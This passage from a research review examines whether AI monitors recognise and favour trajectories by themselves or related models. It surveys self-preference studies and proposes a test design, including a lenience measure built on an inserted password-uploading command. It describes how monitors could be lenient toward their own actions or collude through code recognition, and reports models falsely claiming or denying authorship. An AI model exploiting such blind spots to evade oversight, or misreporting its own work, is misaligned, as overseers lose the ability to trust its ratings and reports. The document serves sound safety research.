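The two studies disagree less when their results are compared as percentages of their rating scales. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a 1–7 scale, and the shift for research proposals is about 2% of the range of a 1–10 scale. Khullar and colleagues' limit of 0.5 points is 5% of their scale, so their data could contain a label effect as large as the one for proposals. The types of work also differ. A judge has little to check in a story outline, whereas the presence of a vulnerability in a patch is a matter of fact, so the label may have less influence on the rating.

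Newer models may be less affected by labels. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its safety evaluations, Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had written them. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that card, Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

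This result is encouraging for monitors that receive a labelled transcript, but it leaves the stronger effect untested. In Khullar and colleagues' experiments, stating the author had much less effect than placing the action in the model's own turn, so a model could pass the label test and still be lenient about something it had just done. The test also does not measure recognition, because the model is told who the author is.

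### Preference for related models in agent transcripts

Experiments on self-preference have to separate bias from real differences in quality. To do this, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths and coding problems with checkable answers. They found that stronger models preferred their own answers mainly because those answers were better. But Khullar and colleagues, summarising the same work, stress that self-preference caused judging errors disproportionately when the model's own answer was wrong. A strong model can thus judge well on average and still judge its own mistakes poorly.

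According to Khullar and colleagues, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) showed that judges can also favour work by other models in their family, a tendency known as family preference. This may matter as much as self-preference for monitoring, because a developer may use one of its models to monitor another.

The closest evidence on agents comes from *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), which tested 14 models as customer service agents for an online shop and an airline. Most models were tested at two settings, making 25 agents in total. Judges read the full transcripts, including the tool calls, and scored each agent's service on a 7-point scale. Separate, mostly automatic checks showed whether the agent had completed the task.

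GPT-5.5 was the stricter judge overall, by about 0.8 points, so a simple comparison of scores would make Claude Opus 4.8 look generous to everyone. The researchers therefore calculated

*D* = [O(Claude) − G(Claude)] − [O(other) − G(other)]

where O and G are the average scores from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for each group of agents. For example, if Opus scored other companies' agents 0.5 points above GPT-5.5 and Claude agents 1.25 points above it, *D* would be 0.75. That is the value they found. The same comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.67.

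Bodhwani and colleagues read this as self-preference by the Claude judges. However, *D* can't show which judge is responsible, since it would be just as large if GPT-5.5 were unusually hard on Claude agents. The transcripts also contain the agents' messages to customers, so the Claude judges may have preferred how Claude agents wrote rather than what they did. A judge might also favour agents from its own model family because they apply the shop's rules as it would, without recognising that they are related to it.

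The bias hardly affected the ranking of the 25 agents. Opus's ranking still correlated at 0.94 with their success on the tasks, and all four judges agreed closely. But a monitor has to accept or reject each action, and an extra 0.75 points can raise a bad action's score above the threshold. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds with the help of a judge from another developer.

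Other recent studies found similar preferences in written answers. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handled customers' complaints. Every judge favoured its own family most, even after the researchers adjusted for how each judge used the scale, though GPT-5's preference was the weakest. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and explicit knowledge of who wrote the answer did not explain the difference.

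Findings like these may depend on wording. On short programs, Barkhordar and Thapa found a clear blind self-preference in only one of four pairings, and it disappeared after normalisation. Chae and colleagues removed the wording altogether by having ten judges score story selections without labels. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores. The researchers then excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores, and controlled for selection quality and judge strictness. After these adjustments, the overall preference was 0.003 points out of 7.

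Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own pattern of choices should be the most familiar to it. But someone else had written every sentence, so the test removed the predictable wording that explanation relies on. The result is more informative about monitors that see actions without prose. Like a trajectory, each selection carried a signal of authorship in its choices, which a classifier could detect, but the judges favoured their own selections only when a label identified the author.

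## What a test of self-recognition on agent actions would need

In at least one study, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether an agent's trajectory was their own. They found that Claude models could often tell on coding tasks, while the GPT and Gemini models they tested did little better than guessing. But the trajectories included the agents' prose and were presented as the models' own earlier turns. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have put a trajectory in a user's message, where a separate monitor would see it, and asked the model whether the trajectory was its own.

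### The closest existing test

Safety researchers sometimes prefill a model's turn, meaning they write text into it, to see how the model continues after apparently misbehaving. This works less well if the model can tell that it did not take the earlier actions. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues wanted to know how often models can tell.

In one experiment, six models worked on a set of 50 SWE-bench bugs. The researchers loaded the saved transcripts into each model's conversation as its own earlier turns and asked, in four different wordings, whether it had produced them. The table gives balanced accuracy.

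| Wording | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 80.0% | 54.3% | 71.0% | 41.0% | 52.0% | 56.9% |
| No mention of inserted text | 53.7% | 52.7% | 77.3% | 42.2% | 51.2% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning before answering | 52.2% | 78.0% | 81.3% | 55.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Warning signs listed | 76.7% | 86.3% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 48.0% | 46.2% |

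Averaged over the four wordings, the Claude models scored between 66% and 74%, and the others between 49% and 52%. If each model attempted each bug once, the margin of error around a chance score would be about 8 points, so the Claude models' best scores are not luck. They also did better here than on ordinary chats, where none of them scored above 59%. GPT-5.2 did better on chats, scoring up to 74%.

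The agents' actions may contribute little to these scores. The transcripts also included the agents' comments on their own work, such as where a bug was and why it occurred. In a separate experiment on everyday preferences, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues gave the model that wrote the inserted text five examples of the target model's normal answers to imitate. Claude Opus 4.5 then detected 6% of the inserted reasoning, down from 34%. Prose style was clearly an important cue in that experiment and may have been one in the coding transcripts too.

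Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a trajectory as their own if it had fixed the bug. When shown a successful trajectory by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed it and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This resembles the quality heuristic, except that the cue is a passing test instead of good writing.

When the software reloaded GPT-5.2's transcripts, it could also accidentally add a tag that was visible to the tested model but not to people reading the log. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that a message was not its own. Removing the tags changed its answers by 24 percentage points on chats and by about 9 points in the other direction on SWE-bench, where each condition had only 47 transcripts.

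The researchers also gave models invented transcripts of agents doing serious harm, such as stealing a model's weights. Claude Opus 4.5 said that 88% of them were not its own. It was right, but the researchers had no transcripts of comparable misconduct by Opus itself to test it on, so the model may simply have been denying bad behaviour.

Two other lines of work are close to this question but do not test it. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) tests whether agents that control a simulated body can identify it in a mirror. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), three large models scored the steps of their own past episodes, reading the same text as the other monitors. This is very close to a monitor's position, but the models scored the steps to detect sabotage, not to identify the author.

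### How the tests differ from a monitor's work

Barkhordar and Thapa tested short programs, but a monitor reads far more. One set of synthetic transcripts in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) had a median of 12 turns and about 4,500 tokens, and real episodes can be much longer. In *Telling FIBS*, 228 steps had prompts too long for a model with a 262,144-token context window. All of these steps came from honest episodes, so leaving out the longest transcripts can change the mix of good and bad behaviour that a monitor is tested on.

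The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* write out their reasoning and then rate, from 1 to 10, how suspicious a trajectory looks, whereas self-recognition tests usually force a choice between two answers. A model that slightly suspects it wrote something may still answer "no" on such a test, but the same suspicion could lower a monitor's rating from 7 to 6.

A test has to measure a monitor's verdicts as well as its answers about authorship, because monitors aren't asked who wrote the actions they review. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues replaced single turns in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue them. Fewer than 1% of each model's continuations mentioned tampering, although Claude Opus 4.6 could detect the replacements fairly well when asked (AUROC 0.80). The replacements may still have affected the replies that didn't mention them.

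The SWE-bench experiment included more strong models than Barkhordar and Thapa's tests, but none as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Both studies used only Python. A model might recognise its own work better in Python, where it has been trained on and has written a great deal of code, than in a language such as Rust.

### Which "self" the question is about

The question "Did you do this?" can have several correct answers for the same trajectory, depending on how the test defines "self". If Claude Opus 4.6 reads a trajectory that another copy of Opus 4.6 produced yesterday, the same model produced it, but in a different conversation. If Opus 4.5 produced it, it came from a closely related model. St. Amand and colleagues list the definition of "self" among the choices that their experiments did not vary.

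| Meaning of "self" | Trajectories that count as the model's own | A demanding comparison |
|---|---|---|
| This run | Those from the current conversation | Another run of the same version |
| This version | Those by any copy of the version | The version before or after it |
| This family | Those by any of the developer's related models | An equally strong model from another developer |
| Distilled relatives | Those by its teacher or student as well | An unrelated model that solves tasks in a similar way |

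When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested a Claude model, they left out trajectories from other Claude models so that it would not be penalised for confusing near-identical models. The high scores therefore don't show that Opus 4.6 can tell its work from Opus 4.5's. They may show that it can recognise the work of Claude models in general.

A monitor in a fresh conversation should be unable to tell apart two runs by the same version, as the first row requires. Both runs come from the same habits, and the monitor has no record of either. This row is therefore a useful check on the test itself, because a monitor that succeeded would have to be using leaked information, such as a tag or a date.

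When the trajectory is in the model's own turns, however, the model can check a reply against what it had intended to say. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that the model makes this comparison just before judging whether it wrote the reply, and that it denied writing a reply it had written when the researchers replaced its original intention with a different one. A copy of the model that reads the same conversation in the same format should form much the same intention, so reloading a saved transcript need not remove this cue, though moving the transcript into a user's message might.

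An agent could also count its tools as part of itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to hold different ideas of themselves, including one in which a model consists of its weights and the tools, access and memory it acts through. Under that definition, the same model in another harness is arguably a different agent. Researchers should state in the test question which meaning of "self" they intend, and report results separately for each kind of related agent.

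### How small clues could add up

A score close to 50% on one short program does not rule out a much higher score on a long trajectory. Suppose a model could judge from any one step whether it was the author, with 55% accuracy, and that its errors on different steps were independent. If it judged 101 steps and went with the majority, it would be right with probability

P(at least 51 correct) = Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101−*k*), for *k* from 51 to 101 ≈ 0.84

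With 11 steps, the same rule would be right only about 63% of the time.

Real steps are not independent. An agent that decides to test after every edit produces many similar steps from a single habit, and a reader who misinterprets the habit will be wrong about all of them. If *ρ* is the average correlation between the judgements on any two steps, then *n* steps are worth roughly

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

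independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 reduces 101 steps to about 50, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to about 9.

| Correlation between steps | Accuracy of a majority vote over 101 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 62% |

Nobody has measured this correlation for models judging their own actions. The calculation also assumes that the model combines the clues properly. Trained classifiers do, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their classifier improved steadily as it received more of a web agent's events. But a language model may not, since models did worse on longer texts in the story-editing tests of Zhu, Bassman and colleagues. On the other hand, a vote gives a routine `git status` as much weight as an unusual repair, while a good reader would give the repair more.

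### A design for the test

The test would start with at least four models: two versions from one family and two strong models from other developers. All would do the same tasks in the same harness with the same instructions, because changing the harness can hide a model's habits. Each model would attempt each task several times.

The researchers would then pair each successful trajectory by the model under test with a successful one by another model on the same task, and pair failures in the same way. Otherwise a model could score well by claiming successful trajectories as its own. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier work showing that longer and more variable trajectories often end in failure, so matching on success also removes some differences in length. The researchers should match the number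 of steps too, as far as they can without discarding most of the data.

Next the researchers would remove everything that could identify the author, apart from the actions themselves. This includes model names, timestamps, the agent's messages and any hidden reasoning. They would also remove code comments and commit messages, because these are prose. They should inspect the exact text sent to the model, since the hidden tags in the SWE-bench experiment did not appear in the ordinary log viewer.

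Cleaning a transcript can make it look unlike anything the model would produce, so the test needs several versions of each one:

- the full transcript,
- the transcript without the agent's messages,
- the same with normalised code in the patches,
- a bare list of action types, such as "search, read, edit, test".

If accuracy falls from 80% to 50% when the messages are removed and only the list of actions remains, the model was recognising prose. If it falls only to 65%, the model must be relying partly on the order of the actions.

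Researchers would show each model the trajectories singly and in pairs, both in a user's message and in the model's own earlier turns. They would tell the model that half of the single trajectories are its own, as St. Amand and colleagues did. Changing the wording of the question moved Claude Opus 4.6's score by more than 30 points, so researchers should choose several wordings in advance and report the results for all of them. They should also record the probability of each answer where the developer allows it.

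A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Barkhordar and Thapa ran simple rules and a trained classifier on the same programs they showed the models, and a test on trajectories should do the same. The rules might choose the trajectory with more tests or fewer errors. The other models should also get the same pairs and the same question. If GPT-5.2 and Gemini pick the same trajectories as Claude when each is asked which is its own, all three are probably choosing the work that looks best.

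### Measuring leniency separately

The risk scores should come from separate conversations that never mention authorship, because asking who did the work could change the rating.

One way to do this is to insert the same unsafe command, such as one that uploads a password file, at the same point in two matched trajectories, one by model X and one by model Y. Both models then rate how safe the command is. Writing *r*(X, Y) for the rating that X gives when the command appears in Y's trajectory, the researchers would calculate

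*L* = [*r*(X, X) − *r*(X, Y)] − [*r*(Y, X) − *r*(Y, Y)]

Suppose X rates the command 4 out of 10 for safety in its own trajectory and 3 in Y's, while Y rates it 3 in both. Then *L* is 1. If X's trajectory made the command look more reasonable, both models should rate it higher there, and *L* would be zero. The command is identical in both trajectories, so a blind spot about that command cannot explain the difference. The researchers would have to check that the command fits equally well into both trajectories.

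Adding the two presentations that Khullar and colleagues used would show whether leniency comes from the surrounding actions or from their place in the conversation. The test would also need to account for missing ratings. On one set of tasks in *Telling FIBS*, one model did not score 1,372 steps of its own episodes, because it gave no verdict or ran out of space. If a monitor more often fails to answer when rating its own work, leaving those cases out would hide the difference.

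Even an *L* clearly above zero would not show that recognition was the cause. To test this, researchers would train one copy of the model to recognise its own trajectories and another on an unrelated choice, such as which trajectory opens more files, and then measure *L* again. Barkhordar and Thapa cite work by Gardner-Challis and colleagues in which a monitor trained to recognise its partner's code still colluded effectively with the comments removed. Without that training, recognition was weak in the same setting.

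### How many trials it would take

To distinguish 55% accuracy from 50% with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a test needs

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

independent trials. In the individual format, that means about 390 trajectories by the model and 390 by others. A stronger ability takes far fewer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues required 327 items in their preference experiment, enough to tell 60% from 50% with a 95% chance of success.

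Adding more tasks is better than repeating a few tasks many times, because trials on the same task resemble each other. Fifty bugs with 16 trials each would give 800 trials. If trials on the same bug have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated steps makes each set of 16 equivalent to 6.4 independent trials, and the whole test equivalent to about 320.

The risk scores may need fewer. If *L* varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an average of 0.5 takes about 126 pairs:

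*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² / 0.5² ≈ 126

An average of 0.2 would take nearly 800. These numbers apply to one model, one presentation and one version of the transcripts. With four models and several presentations and versions, some results will pass the 5% level by chance, so the researchers should name the main comparison before they start.

### What each result would mean

With outcomes matched and prose removed, recognition would be the best explanation if a model picked out its own trajectories more often than chance or the simple rules would, and if other models did not label the same trajectories as their own. The case would be stronger if the model could also reject trajectories from the model most closely related to it. If it could reject only those from other developers' models, it would have recognised its model family rather than its own work specifically.

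To separate self-recognition from familiarity, researchers could compare a model's own trajectories with trajectories by other models that are equally predictable to it. They could measure this predictability at least for open-weight models, which reveal the probability they assign to each action. A model that relies on familiarity would claim both sets equally often, while one that recognises its own work would claim its own more often. The same comparison works for risk scores.

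A score near 50% would count as evidence against a useful ability only if the test had enough trials and the trained classifier succeeded on the same transcripts. If the classifier failed too, the cleaned transcripts may contain no signal. A score well below 50% would mean the model can tell the trajectories apart but attributes them wrongly, as GPT-5.3-Codex did with Claude Opus's programs. Even with enough trials, a score near 50% would apply only to models not fine-tuned for the task, since fine-tuning might bring out the ability.

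A model might also fail every question about authorship and still give a command a lower risk score when it appears among the model's own actions. A developer who ran only the recognition test would then approve a biased monitor.
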